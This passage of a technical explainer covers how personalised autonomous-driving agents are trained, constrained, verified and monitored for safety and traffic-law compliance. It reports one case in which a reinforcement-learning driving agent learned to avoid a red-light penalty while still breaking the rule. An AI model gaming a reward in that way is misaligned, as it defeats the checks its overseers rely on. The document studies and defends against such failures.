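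*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) applies the idea to lorries on a simulated motorway, with safety, time and energy as the objectives. Making safety adjustable is risky, because an operator with a late delivery could give it less priority.

### The Pareto frontier

An agent should never choose an option that is worse than another on every objective, whatever the weights. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto frontier, where no objective can improve without another getting worse.

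The three trajectories used earlier to show the limits of weighted sums scored (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0) for delay and discomfort. All three are on the frontier. A fourth that scored (7, 8) would not be, because (6, 6) has less of both.

Elayan and Kontar looked for the frontier in their recordings of real vehicles in Washington. They scored each moment on safety (a low estimated risk of collision), efficiency (a short gap ahead and little disturbance to the car behind) and what they call interaction (low jerk and gentle braking). Only 43 moments, or 0.23%, were on the frontier, meaning that no other moment scored better on one measure without scoring worse on another. These moments averaged 0.92 for safety and 0.76 for interaction, compared with 0.76 and 0.50 for the rest.

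The share would be small however well the vehicles drove, so it is not good evidence for Elayan and Kontar's interpretation that vehicles rarely do well on all three scores at once. The percentage implies a total of about 18,700 moments, and if the three scores were independent random numbers, about 55 of that many moments would be undominated. The moments also come from different situations, and a car turning left through dense traffic could not have achieved the scores of a car on a clear motorway. A frontier is therefore more informative when it compares the options open to one car at one time.

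None of the three scores measures obedience to the law, so a car that ran a red light smoothly could be on the frontier. Adding legality as a fourth objective would not solve this, because the fastest trajectory would stay on the frontier even if it were illegal. Finding the frontier eliminates dominated options, but someone still has to rank the law above speed.

### Driving from images and words

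A vision-language-action model turns camera images and text into driving actions. Developers usually start with a model already trained on large amounts of images and text, then train it to output a steering command or a planned path. The input text can include a route instruction, the car's speed or a passenger's request, so passengers can describe what they want in words instead of setting weights for the objectives.

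*Drive My Way*, from Wang and colleagues, separates a person's lasting habits from the current request. One network represents the habits by turning a driver's answers to a questionnaire about background and driving history into a list of numbers called a user embedding. A second network turns stretches of recorded driving into lists of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar if they come from the same person and different if they do not, so a new user only needs to fill in the questionnaire. The base model plans as usual, and an added component adjusts its speed and steering to suit the user.

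To handle requests, the researchers changed the weights in the training reward to match the style of the instruction. They compared this version with one whose weights were fixed at 0.35 for safety, 0.35 for efficiency and 0.30 for comfort. Both versions drove the Bench2Drive routes in CARLA, and a route ended at the first collision.

| Instruction | Fixed weights: speed | Fixed weights: routes completed successfully | Adapted weights: speed | Adapted weights: routes completed successfully |
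|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 7.8 m/s | 71.1% | 6.2 m/s | 71.6% |
| Neutral | 7.7 m/s | 70.6% | 6.3 m/s | 71.0% |
| Aggressive | 7.9 m/s | 71.0% | 7.7 m/s | 67.4% |

With fixed weights, the car drove almost the same way whatever the passenger said. Adapting the weights noticeably changed its speed, but the aggressive setting then failed on about four more routes in every hundred.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model's driving resembled that of particular people. They grouped the drivers by their recorded driving, then checked whether the model's driving for each person fell into that person's group. For four drivers, two of whom were not in the training data, it did 88% of the time on average, compared with 40% for a version of the Bonn method. Ten evaluators rated the resemblance at about 8 out of 10. Matching a group is easier than matching an individual, and people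 do not always want a car that drives as they do.

The reward for requests covers safety, efficiency and comfort but not traffic law. Any lawful driving by the model comes mainly from the simulated expert it first imitated.

Kou and colleagues' PADriver puts both the driving rules and the preferred mode in a text prompt. The model describes the scene from an overhead picture of a simulated motorway, gives each of five actions a danger level from 0 to 9 or marks it as not viable, and then picks an action. In fast mode, the model completed 17 of 30 half-minute drives with this reasoning and 3 without it.

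| Mode | Average speed | Average danger level of chosen actions | Drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 66 km/h | 1.4 | 29 of 30 |
| Normal | 72 km/h | 1.8 | 25 of 30 |
| Fast | 87 km/h | 3.2 | 17 of 30 |

Kou and colleagues designed the fast mode to put speed first "while ensuring safety", but it failed in 13 of 30 drives. The model may not follow a rule in its prompt, because nothing outside the model enforces it.

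### Rewarding obedience to traffic rules

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, put the law into the reward. They took a small model that had imitated an automated expert in CARLA and refined it with three rules based on the UK's Highway Code. The rules cover suiting speed to the conditions, keeping a safe distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists at certain crossings and junctions. The refinement has four steps:

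1. A separate vision model lists facts about the scene, such as a wet road or a waiting pedestrian.
2. A logic program works out which rules apply and what they require, such as a longer gap in the wet.
3. The driving model proposes four actions, and a simple model of the car's motion predicts the result of each.
4. Each action scores +1 for every applicable rule it obeys and −1 for every one it breaks. The reward is the average of these scores plus a small bonus for compliance, minus a penalty for differing from the expert's action.

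The best version passed 97.6% of rule checks on about 3,600 new images, up from 92.9%. In the table, 1 means that the model followed the rule in every image where the rule applied, and −1 means that it followed the rule in none of them.

| Rule | After imitation | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Speed for the conditions | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Safe following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Giving way | −1.00 | 1.00 |

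The overall pass rate makes the original model look better than it was. The model passed 92.9% of the checks but never gave way when the rule required it. The refined model's score of 0.80 for following distance means it still broke that rule in about a tenth of the relevant images. Dagda and colleagues think distance is harder to learn because it depends on what the car ahead does.

Before refinement, the model obeyed the speed rule on icy roads only 43.6% of the time. The paper attributes this to demonstrations that broke the rule. Refinement with rewards raised compliance to 100%, so rewards can correct a fault in the demonstrations.

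The model predicted the expert's actions more accurately after it was trained to follow the rules. Throttle error fell from 47% to 19% and steering error from 19% to 5%. Some of this improvement must come from the extra training, which also rewarded agreement with the expert. Dagda and colleagues retrained the model without each rule in turn but never without all three, so the effect of the rules on accuracy is unclear.

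The reward has no term for comfort or progress. The version that obeyed the rules best braked in 38.7% of cases when driving straight, compared with about 30% for the other two versions. The check for giving way covers only whether the car starts the required braking. The same vision model supplied the facts in training and testing, so failing to give way to a pedestrian it missed would not count as a violation in either. The refined model only predicted actions from recorded images and has never driven, even in simulation, so the test could not reveal compounding errors.

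In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) combined legal penalties with passenger commands and had their agent drive on a simulated single-lane street. A passenger can ask it to go fast, drive comfortably or stop. In the fast and comfort modes, the agent loses 10 points for speeding or running a red light and 50 for a collision.

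At first the software penalised the agent for failing to brake within a set distance of a red light. The agent stopped too early when that distance was long, and learned to avoid the penalty while still breaking the rule when it was short. Braoui and colleagues solved this by placing an imaginary stationary vehicle at the stop line whenever the light was yellow or red, or someone was crossing. The agent then stopped as it would behind any other car.

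Neither mode had a collision in 25 test drives. The fast mode was barely faster (an average of 4.5 m/s, compared with 4.4), but it followed other cars 3.0 seconds behind instead of 6.4. When safety prevents the car from doing what the passenger asked, a language model explains why, for example by mentioning a traffic light ahead. Another language model interprets the passenger's requests and asks for confirmation. It interpreted 32 of 33 requests correctly, and its one error was on a request to stop. The reward for stopping also ignores traffic rules, so it doesn't discourage the car from stopping on a pedestrian crossing.

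### Why a penalty is not a limit

A penalty makes violations rarer in the scenes an agent trains on, but it does not prevent the network from choosing an illegal action in another scene. An agent that meets 20 red lights a day and obeys 99.9% of them will run one about every 50 days, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars will run about 20 a day.

Small tests cannot detect rates like these. Braoui and colleagues recorded no collisions in 25 drives, but that result is statistically compatible with a true collision rate as high as 11% per drive.

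Adjustable preferences make this worse, because each set of weights in effect creates a different driver with its own rate of violations. *Drive My Way* and PADriver both failed more often when asked to hurry. The occupant cannot change the Bonn agent's speeding penalty, which is better, but the penalty still competes in a weighted sum with rewards that the occupant can increase. A developer who tests only the default setting will not know how the agent drives under the others.

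### Stronger protection than a penalty

Constrained training replaces the fixed penalty with a budget, such as one violation per 1,000 km. The agent looks for the highest reward it can get within that budget. A common method adjusts the penalty as training proceeds:

new penalty = max(0, old penalty + step × (measured violations − budget)).

The penalty grows while the agent exceeds its violation budget and shrinks while the agent is below it, so the developer no longer has to guess the right value. If training succeeds, the average violation rate in the training scenes stays within the budget, but some preference weights can still exceed it. For example, if half the weights produce no violations and the other half produce twice the budget, the average equals the budget. The developer therefore has to enforce the budget separately for each weighting. Surmann and colleagues note that an earlier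 constrained method had to optimise again every time the preferences changed.

Another approach builds the ranking of objectives into the learning. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) train an agent to estimate the range of likely outcomes of each action under each objective. For each objective, the agent keeps the actions that no other action beats, and the order of the objectives determines how it uses these sets. This prevents a gain in comfort from outweighing a loss of safety, as it could if the scores were added together, but the agent relies on its own estimates and can underestimate a risk.

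Masking removes illegal actions before the agent chooses. If the mask excludes crossing a solid line, the agent cannot select it, regardless of its training or the passenger's weights. The comfort limits that Rothenhäusler and colleagues imposed on their agents worked similarly.

The mask has to look far enough ahead to forbid any action that makes a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 m/s, 40 m from a red light. It can legally keep its speed for two seconds, because it does not reach the line in that time. But it is then 12 m from the line and would have to brake at 8.2 m/s² to stop, which is harder than many road surfaces allow. The mask also needs a way to choose the least bad action when every action is illegal.

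A developer can instead check the model's finished trajectories. *TreeIRL* (2025) describes an earlier system, DriveIRL, that does this. DriveIRL learned from human driving how to score trajectories, and it drove a real car in Las Vegas, where the safety driver had to take over several times. A rule-based filter that discards bad trajectories before scoring substantially improved its safety.

A filter can only reject trajectories the model proposes, so the car needs a fallback if all of them exceed the speed limit. A rule-based planner placed after the model can build its own lawful trajectory, using the model's proposals as starting points.

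| Method | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Nothing about any single drive | A large enough reward outweighs it |
| Constrained training | An average violation rate in the training scenes, if training succeeds | Unfamiliar scenes, or certain preference weights |
| Ranked objectives in training | Lower objectives cannot simply outweigh higher ones | The agent's estimates are wrong |
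| Masking | The agent never chooses an action that the mask forbids | A mask that looks too short a distance ahead, or no legal action left |
| Filter or planner after the model | The car never drives a trajectory that fails the check | A poor fallback, or wrong forecasts of other traffic |

Only masking and the final check constrain each action the car takes, and both depend on the car correctly perceiving its surroundings, including the speed limit.

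A developer should still reward lawful driving in training, because the car needs its fallback less often when more of the trajectories the model proposes are lawful. The rulebook can then rank the proposals. Logging the check's rejection rate for each preference setting will show which settings push the model toward illegal driving.

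## Verifying the specification, the agent and the car on the road

An agent that follows a faulty specification can pass every test and still drive badly, so a developer should check the specification before testing the agent. The developer then tests the agent in simulation and proves results about collisions, and monitors the car for as long as it is in use.

### Finding rules that contradict each other

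A solver is a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true. For rules in STL, the values are signals such as speed over time. If the solver proves that no such signals exist, no car could obey all the rules. *STLSat* (Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver that also picks out the rules (the "unsatisfiable core") responsible for a contradiction.

The earlier rule caps speed at 30 km/h when visibility is below 50 m. A motorway code might also require a speed of at least 60 km/h and at most 130 km/h at all times. If a developer uses a solver to check whether any trip can satisfy all three rules, it will return yes, because a car can drive at 100 km/h on a clear day, when the fog rule doesn't apply.

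The developer therefore adds a condition that visibility falls below 50 m at some moment. At that moment the fog rule allows at most 30 km/h and the minimum-speed rule requires at least 60 km/h, so the solver now finds that the constraints cannot all be satisfied. The core consists of the fog rule, the minimum-speed rule and the added condition. The 130 km/h maximum is not in the core, because the contradiction remains without it. Adding an exception for poor visibility to the minimum-speed rule would resolve the conflict.

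Contradictions that depend on timing are harder to spot. Zamponi and colleagues give an example from crop irrigation. One rule requires that, from any moment in the first 100 time units, the water flow reaches 50 litres a minute at some point between 10 and 40 units later. Another requires that whenever the flow reaches 50, it drops below 5 within 10 units and stays there for another 30. Both rules look reasonable, but the dry spell required by the second exactly fills one of the windows in which the first requires the flow to reach 50. The solver found the conflict in under a second.

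Solvers can have bugs too. Two of the researchers had helped develop an earlier STL solver, which they found could accept contradictory rules. It skipped ahead to save time, and in one case it moved an obligation from time 5 to time 7, past the conflict. They proved that the new method does not make such mistakes. A developer can also guard against them by using separate software to check that the example signal a solver returns with a "yes" satisfies the rules.

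The new solver accepts only linear conditions, which multiply quantities by constants and add the results. The formula for safe following distance contains squared speeds, so a developer would have to approximate it.

The solver's output is useful even for a rulebook, which settles such conflicts using priorities, because it lists the conflicts for which someone has to set those priorities.

### Rules that never apply

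In *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts*, Becker (2024) checked nine German highway rules, formalised by other researchers, for consistency. He redrew them as charts, each with a trigger and a required consequence. For each group of rules, the software searched for a trajectory on which all the triggers occur together, then for one on which the car also does what the rules require. Without the first step, rules could pass just because they were never triggered.

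The check showed that the keep-right rule, as written, forbade the car from ever using another lane, so the rules about changing lanes could never apply. It also revealed a conflict that arose because Becker had translated the ban on overtaking on the right with the forbidden manoeuvre as the trigger and the exception as the consequence. Neither problem is likely to show up in a test drive, where a car that never leaves the right-hand lane would appear to obey every lane-change rule.

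Checking each rule with every subset of the other eight gives 2,304 cases. Most followed from earlier results, so the solver examined only 467, and the analysis took about 80 seconds on a laptop. The software reports a conflict only when it can prove one, so it may miss some.

A rule can also be inapplicable for harmless reasons. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022), which proposed using a model checker to search traffic law for conflicts, mentions the ban on checking a smartphone while driving, which an automated car always obeys.

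Becker explains that failing a consistency check proves that no system could meet all the requirements, while passing shows only that at least one trajectory does. Because the solver sets how everyone on the road moves, that trajectory may depend on other drivers being unusually helpful.

### Settings that leave no lawful action

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) defines two further faults that a solver can find. Rules are over-restrictive if they exclude behaviour the system needs, and insufficient if they permit behaviour it should avoid.

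The test for over-restrictive rules also works for preference settings. Suppose an occupant selects "never change lanes" and the software treats this as a hard limit. The developer models a car in a right-hand lane that ends in 300 m and uses the solver to look for a trajectory that obeys the law, respects the setting and gets past that point. None exists, so the car would stop at the end of the lane. Making the setting a soft constraint solves the problem. A menu with five following gaps, five speeds and three lane-change settings has 75 combinations, few enough to check each one on every type of road.

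The test for insufficient rules would have caught the earlier fault in the formal version of Germany's duty to return to the right-hand lane. A developer who asks the solver for a trajectory that obeys the formal rule but never moves back will get one.

None of these checks shows that a formula means what the legislature intended. That still takes a lawyer.

### Searching for failures

Falsification is an automated search for scenarios in which the agent breaks its specification. Unlike a fixed set of tests, it uses each result to decide what to try next:

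1. The developer describes a type of scenario and gives ranges for its details, such as the speed of another car.
2. The software picks a value from each range.
3. A simulator runs the scenario with the agent driving.
4. The software scores the resulting trajectory against the rules.
5. The score guides the next choice of values, and the loop repeats.

Scenic is a programming language for describing test scenarios. In an example from Chang and colleagues, the tested car approaches a four-way junction. An oncoming car turns right and another car crosses from the side, both driving at 6 to 11 m/s. A pedestrian starts 5 to 15 m ahead and crosses at 1 to 3 m/s. Because these values are ranges, one short program covers an unlimited number of slightly different encounters.

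### How ScenicRules tests an agent

ScenicRules, a benchmark by Chang and colleagues, combines Scenic scenarios with the 19-rule rulebook whose ranking they compared with human judgement. The rules cover collisions, staying on the road and on the correct side of it, clearance, time to collision, speed, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Each rule has its own violation score, such as the kinetic energy involved in a collision.

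Up to three other road users can produce more than a million combinations of positions and manoeuvres, so the benchmark needs a representative sample. Chang and colleagues write each scenario as a short code. For example, [3, A, 1, C, 2] means the tested car turns right, one car ahead goes straight and another in the faster lane turns left. The distance between two scenarios is the number of entries that differ. The software repeatedly adds the scenario furthest from all those already chosen.

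The sample contains 100 scenarios with two other vehicles and 100 with two vehicles and a pedestrian. Every omitted scenario differs from a sampled one in at most two entries. Because each road user has two entries, an omitted scenario could still give one vehicle a different position and manoeuvre. However, the sample includes every pairing of position and manoeuvre for a single vehicle.

These common scenarios contain few emergencies, so Chang and colleagues added 27 near-accident scenarios based on collision reports that companies filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. A language model turned a summary of each report into a Scenic program in about 30 seconds, and most programs needed only minor corrections.

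The tests used two simple agents in the MetaDrive simulator: a rule-based planner that follows a given path, and a policy trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Each agent drove every scenario 30 times with different values, or 6,810 runs in all. At about 20 seconds a run, that takes roughly 38 hours.

| Scenarios | Planner: runs with a violation | Planner: average error value | PPO: runs with a violation | PPO: average error value |
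|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 0.127 | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians | 86.4% | 0.124 | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 0.470 | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 0.265 | 92.7% | 0.105 |

The error value ranges from 0, if the agent breaks no rules, to 1, if it breaks all of them. The PPO agent broke every rule at least once, and the planner broke all but one. The planner did better than the PPO agent in common scenarios but worse in near-accidents, perhaps because it had to follow its given path and could not swerve.

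The search also found different failures in the same scenario. In one run, the agent drove straight across a junction and hit an oncoming car that was turning left. In another, it swerved around the car but left the road and crossed to the wrong side. In the common scenarios with pedestrians, the PPO agent broke 350 different combinations of rules.

These percentages make the results look worse than they are, because a run counts as a violation if the agent breaks any rule, including those on comfort and lane centring. The search also looks for scenarios where the agent fails, so its failure rate doesn't measure performance in ordinary traffic. In some near-accidents, even a perfect driver might have had to break a rule, and the benchmark doesn't separate these from avoidable failures. A developer could separate them by checking whether a planner given everyone's future movements can find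 a better trajectory.

Chang and colleagues do not report how many failures a purely random search would have found, and they leave testing more advanced agents to future work. Their results show that the benchmark can find faults in weak agents, but do not yet show that it can find the rarer faults in strong ones.

### The error value

The error value is the sum of the weights of the broken rules, where each rule's weight is 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. Chang and colleagues then scale this sum to lie between 0 and 1.

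In the parked van example, suppose blockage ranks above lane keeping and lane keeping above clearance, with weights of 4, 2 and 1. Squeezing past inside the lane then scores 1, crossing the line 2 and waiting 4, which matches the rulebook's order. Because the weights are powers of two, each rule outweighs all the rules below it combined, as 4 is more than 2 + 1.

This simple scoring ignores severity. Crossing the line by 20 cm and crossing it by 3 m both score 2. Hitting a bumper at 1 m/s counts the same as hitting it at 15 m/s, although the faster car has 225 times the kinetic energy. A falsifier that relies on the error value also gets little guidance toward collisions, because a miss by 10 cm and a miss by 10 m score the same on the collision rule. The rules on clearance and time to collision partly make up for this.

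Developers should use the error value to sort failures and the violation scores to judge how serious they are. A retrained agent could have the same average error value as before but collide at twice the speed.

### Proving that the car will not cause a collision

Testing covers only the situations that someone thought of or a search found. Online verification instead checks each plan while the car is driving, just before it carries the plan out.

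The verifier uses reachability analysis to compute every position that other road users could lawfully reach. Suppose a car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s in a 13.9 m/s zone, and can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s². After one second it will have moved between 6 and 11.5 m. After two seconds the range is about 6 to 25 m, because the car may have stopped or reached the speed limit. The verifier treats the whole range as occupied.

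The occupied area grows so fast that almost any plan several seconds long will overlap with it. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, solve this by verifying only the start of the plan and adding an emergency manoeuvre:

1. An ordinary planner proposes a comfortable trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do.
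2. The verifier finds the last point on it from which the car can still avoid every position that others could lawfully reach.
3. From that point it plans a fail-safe trajectory that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place. It prefers braking and swerves only if braking is not enough.
4. The car may drive the combined trajectory only if both parts pass the check.

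Suppose the comfortable plan is safe for 1.2 seconds. The car starts following it, and the planner proposes a new plan a fraction of a second later. If the new plan passes, it replaces the old one. Otherwise, the car continues with the old plan and begins its emergency manoeuvre at 1.2 seconds.

The proof is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In every later cycle, it has either a newly verified plan or the previous one, which also ends safely. The proof holds for any planner that proposes the trajectories, including a neural network. Pek and Althoff tested the method on a BMW 7 Series with random steering and acceleration commands.

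Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, use "legal safety" to mean that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. With online verification, the car drove only safe trajectories in critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic, even when the planner proposing trajectories did not account for other road users.

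*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. It asks a model for a ranked list of actions, such as "decelerate and stay in lane", and verifies them in order. If none passes, the car carries out a fail-safe plan. The paper tests four versions in dense simulated motorway traffic, with 30 runs in each of three settings.

| What the check considers | Runs without a collision | Steps spent on fail-safe braking |
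|---|---|---|
| Most likely movements of other traffic | 73–83% | 7% |
| Most likely movements, plus three traffic rules | 97–100% | 25–26% |
| Every lawful movement | 100% | 4–8% |
| Every lawful movement, plus three traffic rules | 100% | 26–27% |

Considering every lawful movement eliminated collisions. Adding rules on safe distance, abrupt braking and speed made the car brake in about a quarter of all steps, mainly because it started most runs too close to the car in front. It still obeyed all three rules in only about two thirds of the steps. The proof covers collisions, but the car follows the traffic rules only where it can.

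One example shows why consistent rules can still conflict on the road. A passenger told the car to "drive faster" as it approached a junction at 7.7 m/s. The model's first two suggestions would have led to a collision. Its third, slowing down in the same lane, was safe but not lawful, because the car was already going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. The car had to use its fail-safe plan and stop. A solver would have found the rules on safe distance and abrupt braking consistent, because a car that slows down earlier can obey both.

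A gentler option is to repair the plan. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses a solver to find which part of a trajectory to change. In one recorded motorway scene, the repaired plan had the car brake to correct both an unsafe gap and speeding.

### What the proof assumes

The guarantee holds only if these assumptions do:

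- **Other road users obey the law.** A driver who swerves across the centre line can still hit the car. Pek and Althoff's prediction adjusts to individuals who misbehave, but they present legal safety partly as a way to show that someone else was at fault.
- **The car sees obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view.** A child behind a parked SUV is not yet in view, so the developer has to add possible hidden pedestrians to the occupied area.
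- **The model of the car is accurate.** A car that can brake at 8 m/s² stops from 20 m/s in 25 m. On ice that allows only 2 m/s², it needs 100 m.
- **The map and the traffic rules are correct.** If the verifier has the wrong priority at a junction, it will leave lawful movements out of the occupied area.

Learned components make these assumptions harder to justify. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) notes that some safety filters derive their limits from past driving data. It is hard to prove that the car will always have a safe next action in a situation unlike any in that data. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) proposes a filter that becomes more cautious as confidence falls. This is sensible, but when the assumptions don't hold, the original guarantee no longer applies and the car is only as safe as the most cautious version of the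 filter.

Guan and colleagues conclude that public evidence for end-to-end driving still consists mostly of benchmark results, and that formal verification of the large models involved is much less developed. For now, it is more practical to prove properties of a small verifier that checks the model's output than of the model itself.

### Adding the occupant's preferences

ScenicRules varies the traffic but not the occupant's preferences. For an agent with adjustable preferences, the search has to cover the preference weights as well as the scenarios.

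Testing every combination of weights separately quickly takes too much computing time. Three weights that add up to one, in steps of 0.1, have 66 combinations. Repeating ScenicRules' 6,810 runs for each would take about 450,000 runs, or 104 days on one computer. Treating the weights as additional ranges in the scenario is more efficient, because the falsifier can then search for a bad combination of passenger and traffic.

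Tests should cover more than the extreme settings. Zoey, the simulated passenger in Mo and colleagues' experiment, crossed her sickness threshold with weights far from any corner of the range. Her susceptibility to sickness also mattered, so the tests should vary it too. If the car keeps learning on the road, the developer should limit its weights to the tested region.

Verification is easier with an independent verifier whose check does not depend on the preference weights, because the proof about collisions then applies at every setting. Lin and colleagues tested their model in 800 recorded urban scenes with no command, with the command "driving aggressively" and with the command "driving cautiously". On average, at least one of the model's top three actions was safe in 99.8% of scenes, and the fail-safe plan covered the rest. The cautious command produced safe suggestions most often.

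The proof does not cover comfort or traffic laws left out of the verifier, so these still need testing at each setting. An aggressive setting may also trigger the emergency manoeuvre more often.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 independent runs without a violation. If its true violation rate were *p* per run, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. In general, the bound after *n* clean runs is

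*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

A single violation in the 3,000 runs would raise it to about 0.16%.

The bound applies only to runs drawn at random from the same distribution of traffic, with the same software and the same setting. A falsifier's runs are not drawn at random, so they cannot provide such a bound. Splitting the runs among several settings weakens the bound for each setting.

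| Clean runs | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000 at one setting | 0.1% |
| 300 at each of ten settings | 1% per setting |
| 12 with an ambulance, out of 3,000 | 22% when an ambulance is present |

The last row is the statistical version of a rule that never applies, a problem that *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) examines in learned agents. Developers should therefore report how often each rule's trigger occurred as well as how often the agent broke the rule.

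Serious crashes are far too rare for developers to evaluate safety by driving alone. To show that an event happens less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* likewise estimates that such an evaluation would take hundreds of millions of miles. Developers can instead simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road and correct for the difference statistically. According to the article, however, the corrected estimates vary so much in complex scenes that the method can become very inefficient.

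### Monitors in the car

A monitor checks rules while the car is driving. It may record a violation, warn someone or trigger a fallback. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) surveys several kinds for learned drivers:

- Safety envelopes check distances and speeds, often with the RSS formulas.
- Hazard monitors compare the planned trajectory with the predicted movement of other traffic.
- Novelty detectors look for inputs unlike the training data.
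- Semantic monitors check written driving rules against a description of the scene.

*Drive the Thoughts* adds a monitor for models that explain their decisions in words. The monitor checks whether the trajectory matches the manoeuvre the model has described. If the model writes that it will give way and then plans to drive on, the mismatch is a fault even if the junction is empty. But a match doesn't show that the manoeuvre is lawful.

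Other monitors check compliance with traffic law directly, like the one Jian and colleagues used in their field test. *REDriver* (2024) also enforces rules while the car is driving. Its rule language is based on STL and can express the traffic laws of China and Singapore, including a Chinese rule that requires fog lights and hazard lights in fog.

A monitor that relies on the same data as the agent will repeat any errors in that data. If the data gives the limit as 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, the monitor won't report speeding when the car drives at 50. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the monitor a separate source, such as an official speed-limit map, and by rechecking recorded drives later with better data.

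### Incidents, software updates and new laws

Incidents on the road reveal cases that the tests missed. Developers can turn each incident report into a program that varies the speeds and positions, as ScenicRules does for its near-accident scenarios. Testing a correction on these variations shows whether it works for the whole type of encounter or only for the recorded one.

Companies should also study events that cause no harm, such as a rise in fail-safe manoeuvres at one preference setting. For this, the car has to record the software version, the setting, the rules in force and any intervention by the supervisor. The UN's new rules for automated driving require data storage, in-service monitoring and reporting, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

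Every change to the system makes some of the earlier evidence out of date.

| Change | What the developer has to repeat |
|---|---|
| A traffic law changes | Legal review, solver checks, comparison of the old and new rulebooks, tests that trigger the new rule |
| The company retrains the agent | Falsification and random tests, since the old violation rates no longer apply |
| The manufacturer adds a preference setting | The check for over-restrictive rules, then tests with that setting |
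| The car gets different brakes or tyres | The verifier's model of the car, and the comfort tests |
| The service moves to another city | Almost everything, starting with the local rules |

Retraining the model does not affect the proof about collisions if the verifier and its assumptions stay the same. Keeping the verifier separate is useful in practice because companies may retrain the model far more often than they change the car's brakes.

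After an update, running the old test scenarios with the same random values on both versions of the agent shows which failures the update fixed and which it introduced. The developer also needs new scenarios, because engineers who have seen the old ones may have tuned the agent to pass them.

### What a safety case must argue

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. According to session reports published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the new UN rules rely more on safety cases, monitoring and the manufacturer's safety management than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This suits a system that will meet situations no official test includes, but it leaves regulators to judge whether the argument is sound.

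For a personalised car, the main claim might be that this version of the software drives safely and lawfully in a named area at every setting an occupant can choose. This depends on several narrower claims, and no single method can support them all.

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The formal rules reflect the law | Review by lawyers | A missed exception or court decision |
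| The rules are compatible and can apply | Solver checks | Situations the model leaves out |
| Developers have looked hard for failures | Falsification | An unrealistic simulator or a narrow search |
| Violations are rarer than a stated rate | Independent random tests | Different traffic, software or settings |
| The car does not cause collisions | Reachability analysis with a fail-safe plan | Missed obstacles, poor grip, unlawful drivers |
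| The company will notice new problems | Monitors and incident reports | A monitor that shares the agent's mistakes |

Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a proof that the car never causes a collision does not show that it stops at red lights when the junction is empty.

The company should also decide in advance what evidence would make it withdraw a claim. For example, it could commit to disabling a preference setting if fail-safe manoeuvres at that setting exceed a stated rate per 1,000 km. If it chose the threshold after seeing the data, it would be tempted to pick one that the car already meets.
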